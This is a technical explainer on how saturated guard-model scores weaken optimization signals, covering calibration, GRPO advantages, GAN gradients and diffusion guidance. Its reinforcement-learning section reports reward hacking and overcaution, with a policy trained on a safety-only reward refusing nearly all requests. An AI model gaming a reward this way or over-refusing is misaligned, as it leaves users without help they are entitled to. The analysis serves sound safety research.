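# Why saturated safety classifiers make poor optimization signals

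## What does it mean to optimize against a safety classifier?

A safety classifier is a model that takes a text or an image and returns a score for how safe or harmful it is. Companies that run chatbots and image generators use safety classifiers to block harmful requests and outputs. Developers also optimize against them, which means training or steering a generative model until its outputs score as safe. This can work poorly even when the classifier is accurate, because many classifiers give almost every output a score very close to 0 or 1. Such scores are good enough for blocking, but they give an optimizer little of the information it needs about which of two passable outputs is better.

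### From text to a decision

Many current safety classifiers for text are language models, known as guard models. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) described an early one from Meta, a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on prompts and responses that experts had labelled. It takes as input a list of forbidden categories, a conversation, and an instruction to assess either the user's message or the chatbot's reply. Its output begins with "safe" or "unsafe". Each of these words is a single token, the unit in which a language model reads and writes text, so the probability of the first token can serve as the classifier's score.

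That probability comes from logits. For every token in its vocabulary, a language model computes a logit, an unbounded number that is higher for likelier tokens. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, give the usual conversion, which keeps the logits of the two label tokens and ignores the rest of the vocabulary:

p(safe) = e^(z_safe) / (e^(z_safe) + e^(z_unsafe))

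Dividing the top and bottom by e^(z_safe) turns this into p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the difference z_safe − z_unsafe. This function is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A classifier that outputs a single number instead of words computes z directly and applies the same function, so one logit z describes both designs. A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a logit of 2 gives 0.88, and a logit of 7 gives 0.999.

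The last step is to apply a threshold. *Don't Walk the Line* (Ball and Haupt, 2026) models a safety filter as a score and a threshold, where an output passes only if its score falls on the safe side. The paper uses a threshold of 0.5 for Llama Guard, but an operator who worries more about harmful outputs than needless refusals can require a higher probability of safety.

To illustrate the steps, suppose a user with a severe toothache asks a chatbot how much paracetamol they can take, and whether they can add a cold remedy. The question is risky because a paracetamol overdose damages the liver, and many cold remedies contain the drug. The chatbot can give four replies, and a guard model gives them the following invented scores.

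| Reply | Logit z | Score p(safe) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful: gives the correct daily limit and warns that cold remedies may contain paracetamol | 7.6 | 0.99950 |
| Evasive: remarks that pain differs from person to person and suggests reading the label | 8.4 | 0.99978 |
| Bare refusal: "I can't help with that." | 9.5 | 0.99993 |
| Subtly harmful: gives the correct daily limit, then adds that cold remedies do not count towards it | 7.9 | 0.99963 |

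All four pass any reasonable threshold, including the one that could put the user in hospital. Both the high scores and the mistake are plausible. Liu and colleagues found that several well-known guard models made most of their predictions with more than 90% confidence. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns the probability of a safety label, on 267 responses that people had labelled harmful. Jev passed 30 of them as safe with a confidence of at least 0.93.

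### Filtering, differentiating and rewarding

A filter acts on finished outputs. If a reply's score clears the threshold, the user sees the reply; otherwise, the system usually shows a refusal. Filters also select training data. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) had a reasoning model write its own training examples, kept the ones that Llama Guard 3 labelled safe, and fine-tuned the model on those. In both settings, all that matters is whether each output's score falls on the correct side of the threshold. The filter in the toothache example makes one error, on the harmful reply, and it would make the same error if that reply had scored 0.7. For the helpful reply, scores of 0.8 and 0.9995 lead to the same result.

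A more demanding approach is to differentiate through the classifier. A neural network is a chain of smooth operations, so a computer can work out how the score would change if each input value changed slightly. These sensitivities form the gradient, which gives the direction in which to alter an output (or the model behind it) to raise the score. This works well for images, whose pixels can be made slightly brighter or darker, but is harder for text because a word can't be changed by a small amount. Some text methods, such as Plug and Play Language Models, therefore use a small classifier's gradients to adjust the generator's internal activations rather than its words.

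The standard example for images is classifier guidance of a diffusion model, a generator that starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps. At each step the classifier's gradient nudges the unfinished image. *Modular Energy Steering for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with Foundation Models* (2026) applies this to safety by sampling from a reweighted distribution in which images with an unsafe concept are less likely. In terms of gradients, the rule is:

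∇ log p_safe(x) = ∇ log p(x | prompt) − λ ∇ log p(unsafe concept | x)

The first term on the right points towards images that fit the prompt. The second is the classifier's gradient, which the minus sign turns into a push away from the unsafe concept, and λ sets the strength of that push. Most safety classifiers work on clean images, but the image is still noisy halfway through the process. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) addresses the same difficulty, and applies its correction to the text embedding, the list of numbers that represents the prompt, instead of to the pixels. In either case, the correction needs a nonzero gradient. A classifier can be right about an image and still be useless for guidance if small changes to the image don't change its score.

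Reinforcement learning can use a classifier's score without its gradient, so the classifier may even be a commercial service that returns only a number. Training needs different outputs to receive different scores.

### Policy, reward and advantage

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, each output receives a score, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains how the field's terms apply to language models. The policy is the model being trained, seen as a probability distribution over possible replies to a prompt. The reward is the score, usually given to the reply as a whole. It often comes from a reward model, which developers train on people's comparisons of replies, but a safety classifier can supply it instead.

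The policy learns from a reply's advantage, not from the size of its reward alone. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) defines the advantage as the reply's reward minus the average reward that the policy expects for that prompt. A positive advantage makes the reply more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. When the advantage is zero, the reward does not change the policy. A policy therefore learns nothing from the reward if all its replies earn 0.9995, just as it would if they all earned 0.2.

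Most training of this kind also includes a KL penalty, a cost for drifting away from the model that training started from. The full objective is

average reward − β · KL(policy ‖ starting model)

where the KL divergence measures how far apart the two distributions are. The starting model already writes fluent and mostly sensible text, and the penalty discourages the policy from giving that up for a slightly higher score. A large β keeps the policy close to home. A small one, as Lambert puts it, gives the optimizer more freedom to chase reward.

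Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a widely used algorithm for this training, and *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it. Older methods such as Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) train an additional network to predict the average reward. GRPO estimates it from a group of samples instead. The policy writes several replies to the same prompt, the classifier or reward model scores each one, and the algorithm computes

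advantage of reply i = (reward of reply i − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The update then raises the probability of the tokens in replies with a positive advantage and lowers it for the others, within limits on how much one update can change. The KL penalty enters as a separate term, outside the advantage. In the Jev experiments, Lee and colleagues sampled 8 replies to each of 32 prompts at every step, for 300 steps, so the judge's scores on 76,800 replies shaped each run.

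Suppose the four replies about paracetamol form one group, and a better judge gives the harmful reply a reward of 0 and the others a reward of 1. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the harmful reply gets an advantage of −1.73 and each of the others gets +0.58. These advantages correctly push the model strongly away from the dangerous advice, but they reinforce the bare refusal as much as the helpful answer because both receive the same reward.

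If the guard model from the table supplies the reward instead, and its verdict is scored as 0 or 1, all four replies receive a reward of 1. Every advantage is then zero, and the policy learns nothing from a group that contains a dangerous answer. If the guard model's probability serves as the reward, the rewards differ by at most 0.0004 before normalization. They also rank the replies in the wrong order for anyone who wants a useful chatbot, with the bare refusal first and the helpful reply last, just behind the harmful one.

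A policy that followed this order towards ever more refusals would be reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes something close to this. The team trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a reward of 1 when their guard model labelled both the reasoning and the answer safe, and 0 otherwise. In the mode without visible reasoning, the model's safety rate, as measured by a different guard model, rose from 64.7% to 100%, while its refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. This is a mild case because the model did become safer, but the team also wanted it to be helpful, and the reward had no term for helpfulness.

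### Saturation and its look-alikes

A score is saturated when it is so close to 0 or 1 that a change in the logit barely changes it. Moving a logit from 0 to 1 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, but moving it from 8 to 9 raises the probability by only about 0.0002, because the sigmoid is almost flat there.

Reinforcement learning can sometimes still learn from saturated scores. If the guard model had given the harmful reply about paracetamol a score of 0.0004, all four scores would be saturated, but GRPO could still learn from the large gap between scores. Saturation becomes a problem for a reward when all the likely replies fall at the same end of the curve. It is always a problem for gradient methods, because they depend on the slope of the score at the current output, and the curve is flat at both ends.

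A hard label resembles a saturated score, but the cause is different. Someone has applied a threshold and discarded the probability, so replies with scores of 0.55 and 0.99 both receive a 1. Lee and colleagues treated this as a separate design choice and trained policies with the same judge in both forms, using one minus the probability of harm in some runs and a 0 or 1 cut at 0.5 in others. A developer who has only the label cannot recover the differences between the original scores. When a score is saturated, the logits may still differ, as they do in the table, where they range from 7.6 to 9.5. Such differences may not track anything of value, and in the table they do not.

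The remaining look-alike is a nearly deterministic policy, which gives practically the same reply every time. If the chatbot answers "I can't help with that" in 999 cases out of 1,000, a group of eight replies will almost always be eight copies of that sentence, and even a flawless classifier would have to give them equal rewards. Razin and colleagues treat this as a special case of a more general condition, in which a policy's likely replies to a prompt receive nearly equal rewards for whatever reason. They consider near-determinism itself unlikely in language models, except in extreme cases.

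A policy can behave consistently, however, without repeating the same text. In *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models on harmful prompts with a reward of 0 or 1 for safety. The sampled texts varied, but the replies in a group were often all safe or all unsafe, and in one analysis half of the groups of eight were entirely unsafe. Every advantage in such a group is zero. The same is true when every reply is safe, and if 99% of a policy's replies to a prompt are safe, only about 8% of groups of eight will contain an unsafe one.

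These conditions can occur together, and each can appear in a training log as a row of equal or nearly equal rewards. The sampled replies and their logits help to separate them. If the eight replies are near-copies of each other, the policy is probably the cause. If the replies differ in ways that matter and their logits differ too, the information was lost in the sigmoid or at the threshold. If such replies have equal logits, the classifier does not distinguish them, and reading its output differently will not help.

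## How saturated are real safety classifiers?

Most guard models that researchers have measured give most of their verdicts with near-certainty. A few do not, which suggests that saturation comes partly from how developers build a classifier, not only from the task of judging safety.

### Why training produces extreme scores

Developers usually train a classifier with cross-entropy, a loss equal to −log p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. For an example labelled safe, this works out as

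loss = −log p(safe) = log(1 + e^(−z))

The loss is 0.69 at a logit of 0, 0.13 at a logit of 2, 0.018 at 4 and 0.0003 at 8. It never reaches zero, so increasing the logit always lowers the loss slightly, even when the classification is already correct by a wide margin.

Suppose the training data are separable, meaning that some setting of the classifier's weights puts every example on the correct side of the threshold. Doubling all the logits then lowers the loss on every example without changing any verdict, and doubling them again lowers it further. The last layer of a guard model is linear, so doubling that layer's weights is enough to double every logit. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) states that no finite weights minimize the loss, and that training can drive the loss towards zero only if the weights grow without limit. In practice the logits stay finite,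 because the gradient on each logit shrinks as the logit grows and developers stop training after a limited number of passes.

A hard label doesn't limit how large the logit can grow during training. Suppose nine out of ten annotators consider a reply safe. If the dataset recorded a target of 0.9, the loss would be lowest at a score of 0.9, which is a logit of about 2.2, and any larger logit would raise it. A dataset that records only the majority verdict sets the target at 1, which no finite logit reaches, so a larger logit always lowers the loss. Conflicting labels on similar texts can still limit scores, because the loss is lowest when replies that the classifier can't distinguish are scored at the share of them labelled safe. But a large model can often distinguish them by memorizing details, which makes the data separable again.

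Real safety data seem to come fairly close to this condition. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, projected a small text classifier's internal representation onto a single line. The projection separated harmful from harmless texts with an AUC of 0.926, so a random harmful text falls closer to the harmful end of the line than a random harmless one about 93% of the time. The full network has hundreds of millions of adjustable weights, so it can fit its training examples much more closely than one line can.

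*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) points to a further cause. Any cue that helps a guard model predict its one-word verdict lowers the loss. The team revealed test prompts from left to right, 10% at a time, and recomputed the score at each step. Conventional guards often jumped from a low probability of harm to near-certainty when one suspicious fragment appeared. In one example the fragment was "credit card details", and moving it elsewhere in the prompt could reverse the verdict.

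### Saturation is not the same as overconfidence

An extreme score can be correct. The probability of safety for a lentil soup recipe should be very close to 1, so 0.9999 is a reasonable score. A classifier is overconfident only if it is right less often than its scores imply.

The usual measure of this is the expected calibration error, or ECE. A classifier's confidence is the probability of the label it chose, so with two labels it is always at least 0.5. To compute the ECE, researchers sort N predictions into bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions there, and average the gaps:

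ECE = Σ (n_m / N) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

where n_m is the number of predictions in bin m. Suppose a guard model judges 100 replies. It gives 80 verdicts with a confidence of 0.98, of which 72 are right, and 20 with a confidence of 0.70, of which 15 are right. The first bin has an accuracy of 0.90 and a gap of 0.08. The second has an accuracy of 0.75 and a gap of 0.05. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.074, or 7.4%.

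A classifier can have a low ECE and still be fully saturated. If it gives every verdict with 99.9% confidence and is right 99.9% of the time, its ECE is zero, yet its scores hardly distinguish one safe reply from another. A classifier that is always 60% confident and right 90% of the time has an ECE of 30%, though none of its scores are saturated. ECE shows how far to trust a guard model's probabilities, but a developer optimizing against the model also needs to know how its scores are distributed.

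### How well calibrated are guard models?

Liu and colleagues made the first broad measurement, covering nine guard models and 12 public benchmarks. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence. Llama Guard 2 and two classifiers from the HarmBench project were also overconfident. Two Aegis guards from NVIDIA and MD-Judge were not overconfident, although the Aegis guard with the more permissive policy still gave more verdicts above 90% confidence than below.

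No model was well calibrated on average. The lowest average ECEs were 14.4% for prompts, from WildGuard, and 11.4% for responses, from MD-Judge, both above the paper's 10% threshold for poor calibration. WildGuard did best on prompts despite its extreme scores, presumably because it classified most prompts correctly. ECE also varied widely between benchmarks. Llama Guard's was 9.0% on a set of prompts from OpenAI and 68.1% on the HarmBench prompts, all of which are harmful. An error that large is possible only if the model confidently classified many of them as safe.

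On a set of adversarial prompts, WildGuard reached an F1 score of 92.8%. F1 combines the share of harmful items a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct. WildGuard's expected calibration error (ECE) on the same prompts was 34.9%, so a guard model can be mostly correct and still give unreliable probabilities. Overconfidence can explain only part of this ECE, because it cannot add more than the error rate, and an F1 of 92.8% allows errors on at most about 13% of the prompts. Unless the two figures rest on different calculations, much of the ECE must come from correct verdicts with too little confidence.

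In 2026, Lek and colleagues tested 12 existing guard models, including newer ones, on seven datasets that none of the models was supposed to have trained on. They computed ECE, the Brier score (the average squared difference between the predicted probability of harm and the true label, 0 or 1) and the log loss (cross-entropy on the test data). A guard model that assigned every input a probability of 0.5 would have a Brier score of 0.25 and a log loss of 0.69. The table shows some of their results, and lower is better in every column.

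| Guard model | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 9.5% | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 10.9% | 0.104 | 0.48 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 (5B) | 11.8% | 0.108 | 0.35 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 12.7% | 0.127 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 13.8% | 0.113 | 0.48 |
| ShieldGemma (27B) | 16.1% | 0.166 | 0.51 |

The newer models are not clearly better calibrated than the older ones. Llama Guard 4 did worse than its predecessor on all three measures, and its log loss is worse than that of a model that always answers 0.5. Its Brier score implies that most of its verdicts were right, so the likely cause is a minority of errors with extremely large logits. If all its scores were close to 0 or 1, the error rate would roughly equal the Brier score, about 13%. To produce the observed log loss, those errors would need an average loss of about 13 each, which corresponds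 to a logit of 13 in the wrong direction, or odds of several hundred thousand to one.

A classifier can rank well and still be poorly calibrated. Averaged over the benchmarks, Qwen3Guard's 8B model was the best at ranking harmful items above harmless ones, but its ECE was higher than WildGuard's. The guard model that Lek and colleagues built had the lowest ECE, 8.75%. It scores a text by how well each label helps it reconstruct the words, so the score depends on the whole text rather than on a single verdict word.

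General-purpose language models have the same problem when used as moderators. *Safety-Flag* (2026) found ECEs from 12.7% for OLMo-2-7B to 36.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama model flagged too much, and its ECE was 3% on harmful items but 73% on harmless ones. A moderator that confidently flags almost everything will look well calibrated on harmful items because it is nearly always right about them. OLMo flagged too little, and it missed more harmful items than any other ranked model despite having the lowest overall ECE.

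### Counting the extreme scores

Ball and Haupt measured the score distribution more directly. Before doing any fine-tuning of their own, they took completions from three sizes of Qwen2.5 and from Gemma-2-9B, and counted how many received a Llama Guard 2 score below 0.1 or above 0.9.

| Type of prompt | Share of scores outside 0.1 to 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Adversarial | 80% to 93% |
| Harmful | 87% to 98% |
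| Benign | 99% to 100% |

The ranges cover the four models. On adversarial prompts, the smallest Qwen model had the lowest share and Gemma the highest.

These figures are close to what a developer would see at the start of training, since they describe a real policy's outputs rather than a benchmark's examples. However, the count includes scores that are merely confident along with those that are practically 1. A score of 0.9 corresponds to a logit of only 2.2, and an optimizer can still use the difference between 0.9 and 0.99. The count also combines scores near 0 with scores near 1. Nearly all the completions for benign prompts probably scored as safe, but those for adversarial prompts may have landed at both ends, which would leave large differences for reinforcement learning to use.

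Saturation is most extreme in guard models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for safety classification and compared its scores with and without reasoning. With reasoning, most scores fell below 0.1 or above 0.9, including many for inputs the model misclassified. Without it, more scores fell between 0.3 and 0.7, and the errors were less confident.

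The team also traced how the confidence built up by interrupting the reasoning after each token and measuring the probability of an "unsafe" verdict at that point. For one harmless input, a Llama model's probability rose from 9% to 99%. The average over many false alarms also rose steadily. A plausible explanation is that a guard model's reasoning already supports one verdict by the time the model has to choose, so the final probability mostly reflects whether the verdict matches that reasoning.

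Polarized scores made the classifier less useful even as a filter. Chegini and colleagues set the threshold so that the model flagged no more than 1% of harmless items. At that threshold, it caught 40.0% of harmful items without reasoning but only 13.8% with it, although reasoning improved its overall accuracy. Rescaling the scores would not recover the loss, because this measure depends only on their order. Too many harmless items scored as high as harmful ones.

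Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, found a more extreme case among guard models that judge both text and images. 99.8% of the scores from a 3-billion-parameter reasoning guard were practically 0 or 1. Na's own guard, which outputs a probability in one step without reasoning, had an ECE of 4.3% and slightly higher accuracy on responses. The two models differ in more than reasoning, so this comparison is weaker evidence about the cause than the Llama 3 comparison, but it does show that a competitive safety classifier can give graded scores. Na's guard also limits its logits to between −10 and 10, but Na did not test whether this contributed to the better calibration.

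### Cases with no single right label

Even a perfectly trained classifier would struggle to label some texts as simply safe or unsafe, because the right label depends on the application. A frank description of drug use might be acceptable on a public health site and forbidden in an app for children. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* addresses this with three labels: "Unsafe" for content that is harmful in most settings, "Safe" for content that is harmless in most settings, and "Controversial" for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or the application's rules.

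The team had few examples of controversial content, so they created the "Controversial" label from disagreements between models. They split the training data into two halves. On each half they trained models with different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, which made some models strict and others permissive. These models then labelled the other half, and the team marked an example "Controversial" when the strict and permissive models disagreed. The label therefore marks texts whose verdict changes with the mix of training data, which is a reasonable but indirect measure of disagreement between people or policies.

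An operator can treat the classifier's middle label, "controversial", as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode) without changing the model. Neither mode is better on every benchmark. The 8B model's F1 score on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, was 68.9% in strict mode and 82.8% in loose mode. On the Aegis benchmark, it was 91.4% in strict mode and 76.0% in loose mode.

This also complicates the calibration results. A binary classifier that gives a controversial text a 99% probability of harm will look accurate under a benchmark policy that counts the text as harmful and badly overconfident under one that doesn't. When Lek and colleagues ran Qwen3Guard in strict mode, its ECE ranged from 3% on one set of responses to 27% on a set of prompts from OpenAI, where strict mode also scores poorly in the Qwen team's own tests. Some of the apparent miscalibration may come from a mismatch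 between the model's definition of harm and the benchmark's. Liu and colleagues also tried correcting the probabilities after training, but this cannot settle which definition is right.

Finer labels can preserve some of the information that two labels discard. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) describes a guard model for text and images that learns five ordered levels of safety. Its scores formed five groups in the right order, with most of the overlap between neighbouring levels. Five annotators also compared 600 pairs of items, and their judgments agreed with the model's ordering much more often when the two scores were far apart. Pairs with similar scores remained ambiguous, so even on a graded scale, a very small difference in score is weak evidence that one output is safer than another.

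## Why does a saturated classifier give almost no gradient?

In a saturated classifier, the logit may still change substantially when the output being scored changes, but the sigmoid compresses that change so much that the score barely changes.

### The slope of the sigmoid

Differentiating p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) gives

dp/dz = e^(−z) / (1 + e^(−z))²

Since 1 − p equals e^(−z)/(1 + e^(−z)), the right-hand side is simply p times 1 − p:

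dp/dz = p(1 − p)

At each end of the curve, one of these two factors is close to 0, so the product is too.

| Logit z | Score p | Slope p(1 − p) | Share of the maximum slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 42% |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.0177 | 7% |
| 8 | 0.99966 | 0.00034 | 0.13% |

Negative logits have the same slopes as positive logits of the same size, because swapping p and 1 − p leaves the product p(1 − p) unchanged. Far from zero, each additional unit of distance from zero divides the slope by about 2.7.

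An optimizer can't change the logit directly. It changes the pixels of an image or the hidden state of a language model, and the logit changes as a result. If x stands for whatever the optimizer can adjust, the chain rule gives

∇ₓp = p(1 − p) · ∇ₓz

The last term, ∇ₓz, measures how strongly the logit responds to each pixel or activation. The sigmoid multiplies every component of this term by the same factor. If a small change to an image raises the logit by 0.1, the score rises by about 0.025 at a logit of 0, but by only about 0.00003 at a logit of 8. When training the generator, the chain rule continues back to its weights, so the same small factor multiplies every weight's gradient.

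A steeper logit doesn't make up for this. Doubling the weights in the classifier's last layer doubles ∇ₓz, but it also moves an output from a logit of 8 to a logit of 16, where the sigmoid's slope is about 3,000 times smaller. The gradient of the score is therefore about 1,500 times smaller.

Rounding can turn a tiny slope into exactly zero. Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which the largest value below 1 is about 0.996. Any score above about 0.998, which corresponds to a logit of about 6.2, rounds up to 1. All four replies about paracetamol, with logits from 7.6 to 9.5, would score exactly 1. The older float16 format has finer steps, so scores round to 1 above a logit of about 8.3, and with ordinary 32-bit numbers the threshold is about 17. If a program computes the slope from the rounded score, 1 − p is exactly 0, and no later multiplication can restore the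 gradient.

Rounding affects scores near 0 much less, because these formats store small numbers with about the same relative precision as large ones. Of the four replies, the most suspicious has a probability of harm of about 0.0005, and the least suspicious has one of about 0.00007. A program that computes these probabilities directly can distinguish them in bfloat16, even though both probabilities of safety round to 1.

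### What the logarithm restores

Many methods maximize log p instead of p. The derivative of log p with respect to p is 1/p, so the slope becomes

d(log p)/dz = (1/p) · p(1 − p) = 1 − p

The logarithm cancels the factor p, which is small for outputs the classifier scores as unsafe, but leaves the factor 1 − p, which is small for outputs it scores as safe.

| Logit z | Score p(safe) | Slope of p | Slope of log p |
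|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | 0.00034 | 0.00034 | 0.99966 |
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.0177 | 0.982 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.0177 | 0.018 |
| 8 | 0.99966 | 0.00034 | 0.00034 |

Taking the logarithm makes the gradient about 3,000 times larger at a logit of −8 but barely changes it at a logit of 8. This helps a developer repair clearly unsafe outputs, which receive almost the full gradient until they approach the threshold, where it starts to fade. It doesn't help with outputs that already pass, such as the harmful reply about paracetamol. That reply has a logit of 7.9, so even with the logarithm, the gradient is less than a thousandth of the logit's.

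The asymmetry reverses if a method lowers the log-probability of harm instead of raising the log-probability of safety, because the slope of −log(1 − p) is p, not 1 − p. *Modular Energy Steering* uses a guidance rule of this form, which subtracts the gradient of log p(unsafe concept). If a sigmoid supplies that probability, the rule pushes hardest on images that already score as safe and barely pushes on images that the classifier confidently scores as unsafe. Increasing the guidance strength λ doesn't correct the imbalance, because λ multiplies the gradient by the same factor for every image.

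### The original case: generative adversarial networks

Researchers met this problem years earlier in generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train two models against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator is a classifier that outputs the probability D that an image is real. The generator learns through the discriminator's gradient, and in the original version it minimizes the average of log(1 − D) over its own images. The slope of this loss with respect to the discriminator's logit has size D, so it is close to zero when the discriminator confidently classifies an image as fake, which is when the generator most needs to improve.

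In practice, the generator's updates got worse as the discriminator improved, although in theory a better discriminator should give the generator a better signal. In *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) set out to explain why.

A generator that turns 100 random numbers into thousands of pixel values can reach only a thin sheet within the space of all possible images, much as a line drawn on paper covers no area. Real images probably lie on thin sheets too. Two such sheets almost never coincide over a whole region, so there is a perfect discriminator that outputs 1 for practically every real image and 0 for practically every generated one. This discriminator is constant around almost every image, so its gradient there is zero.

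Their vanishing-gradient theorem extends this to discriminators that are only nearly perfect. Suppose the actual discriminator's value and slope together differ from the perfect one's by less than ε. The length of the generator's gradient is then less than

M · ε / (1 − ε)

where M limits how strongly the generated images respond to the generator's weights. The reason is that the gradient of log(1 − D) equals −∇D/(1 − D). On generated images the perfect discriminator has a value and slope of 0, so the actual ∇D is smaller than ε and the denominator is larger than 1 − ε. As the discriminator approaches perfection, ε goes to zero, and so does everything that the generator could learn from.

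To test this, Arjovsky and Bottou trained a DCGAN, a standard image GAN at the time, for 1, 10 and 25 passes through the data. At each stage they froze the generator and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The discriminator sometimes reached perfect accuracy in fewer than 50 steps, and its error fell quickly towards zero even against the generator trained for 25 passes, whose images were already good. After 4,000 steps, the generator's gradient had shrunk by a factor of up to 100,000.

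The theorem doesn't apply directly to safety classifiers, because they usually learn from a fixed dataset instead of continuing to train against one generator, and nothing guarantees that safe and harmful outputs lie on separate sheets. The experiment is still a warning, because the extra training that made the discriminator more accurate also made its gradient useless.

The 2014 paper that introduced GANs already proposed a remedy, now known as the non-saturating loss. The generator minimizes −log D instead of log(1 − D). The slope then has size 1 − D, which is close to 1 for images that the discriminator confidently rejects, including nearly all of a new generator's images.

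However, the non-saturating loss can be unstable. When Arjovsky and Bottou repeated their experiment with it, the gradients grew quickly as the discriminator trained, except when the generator had already converged. The gradients also became noisier, and updates based on them made the images markedly worse. The factor 1 − D can't exceed 1, so the growth must come from the logit, which gets steeper as training enlarges the discriminator's weights.

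A second theorem in the paper suggests why such gradients might be useless as well as large. The gradient of −log D is −∇D/D, and both ∇D and D are close to zero on generated images when the discriminator is nearly perfect, so the update is a ratio of two small errors. If these errors are independent random noise, each component of the update follows a Cauchy distribution centred on zero, which produces extreme values so often that its variance is infinite. The updates would vary wildly and have no consistent direction. Arjovsky and Bottou concede that the independence assumption is too strong, so the experiment is better evidence of instability than the theorem.

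### How guidance fades during denoising

Classifier guidance of diffusion models uses log p from the start, but it still runs into the flat end of the curve. Let xₜ be the noisy image with t denoising steps left, and y the label that the finished image should have. Bayes' rule splits the probability of the image given the label into two parts, and in terms of gradients it becomes

∇ log p(xₜ | y) = ∇ log p(xₜ) + ∇ log p(y | xₜ)

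The diffusion model supplies the first term and the classifier the second. At each step, the diffusion model predicts the mean μ of the next, slightly cleaner image. The sampler shifts this mean along the classifier's gradient and adds a little fresh noise:

xₜ₋₁ = μ + s · σₜ² · ∇ log p(y | xₜ) + noise

Here σₜ² is the variance of the noise and s is the guidance scale. Practitioners usually set s above 1, which makes the images more convincing but less varied.

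An image classifier often has hundreds of labels, each with its own logit f. The gradient of the log-probability is then

∇ log p(y | x) = ∇f_y − Σ p(i | x) ∇f_i

where the sum runs over all labels i. Once the classifier gives almost all the probability to y, the sum is nearly equal to ∇f_y and the two terms cancel. With two labels, the formula reduces to the (1 − p)∇z of the previous derivation.

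This cancellation can happen long before the image is finished. A blurred outline in the right colours may be enough for a classifier to recognize a bird, and the later steps then add the beak and feathers with almost no guidance. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-driven Sampling and Training Scheme for Conditional Diffusion Generation*, say they were the first to identify the problem. They generated 5,000 images using a classifier trained on noisy images, and counted guidance as lost once the gradient's length fell below 0.15. Almost every sample lost guidance too early.

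Javid, Bagheri and González-Prelcic (2025), in *Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization*, tracked the classifier's confidence during denoising. Average confidence rose more gradually, but the most confident quarter of the samples stayed near certainty for most of the process. Because the slope of log p is 1 − p, guidance for those samples must have been weak from early on. This is inferred from confidence, but it agrees with the gradients that Li and colleagues measured. Javid and colleagues respond by improving calibration and changing the guidance formula.

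In an example from *Elucidating the Design Space of Classifier-Guided Diffusion Generation* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the gradient for an image of a dog fades only in the last 50 of 250 steps. Li and colleagues found that the gradient faded at different points for different samples, which makes the fading hard to correct with a fixed schedule.

All these measurements come from classifiers of everyday objects and animals, and the fading gradient may do less damage in safety guidance. If a late denoising step adds something that the classifier scores as unsafe, p(safe) falls and the gradient of log p(safe) returns. Harmful details that barely change the score are still a problem, because the gradient then stays close to zero.

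### A larger gradient can still point the wrong way

A developer can multiply a tiny gradient by a large number. For a classifier with two labels, this undoes the effect of the sigmoid unless rounding has already reduced the gradient to zero. The gradients of p, log p and z are all positive multiples of ∇ₓz, so they are identical once scaled to the same length. But rescaling doesn't change the direction of ∇ₓz, and there are reasons to doubt that direction.

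One reason is that cross-entropy depends on the classifier's scores for its training examples, not on the slope around them, so a classifier can score every example well while its slopes point in odd directions. An example's training signal also shrinks as its logit grows, so further training on an example the classifier already scores confidently does little to shape the surrounding region.

*Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* (Sahu, Banerjee and Wu, 2026) proves that a classifier's probabilities can be almost perfect while their gradients are badly wrong. The proof adds fine ripples to the true probability. A ripple with height 1/n and frequency n gets lower as n grows, but its slope depends on height times frequency, which stays at 1. In a simulation with 50 input dimensions, raising n from 10 to 1,000 cut the error in the probabilities, measured by KL divergence,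 from about 0.002 to 0.0000002, while the mean squared error of the gradient stayed at about 0.34. With taller ripples, of height 1/√n, the probabilities still improved, but the gradient's error rose from about 4 to about 300.

The true probabilities in this simulation lay between 0.2 and 0.8, so a gradient can be wrong even when the classifier is not saturated. Real classifiers may not contain such regular ripples. Sahu and colleagues also proved that accurate probabilities give accurate gradients if the classifier is smooth enough, but they note that typical deep networks may not meet one of the proof's conditions.

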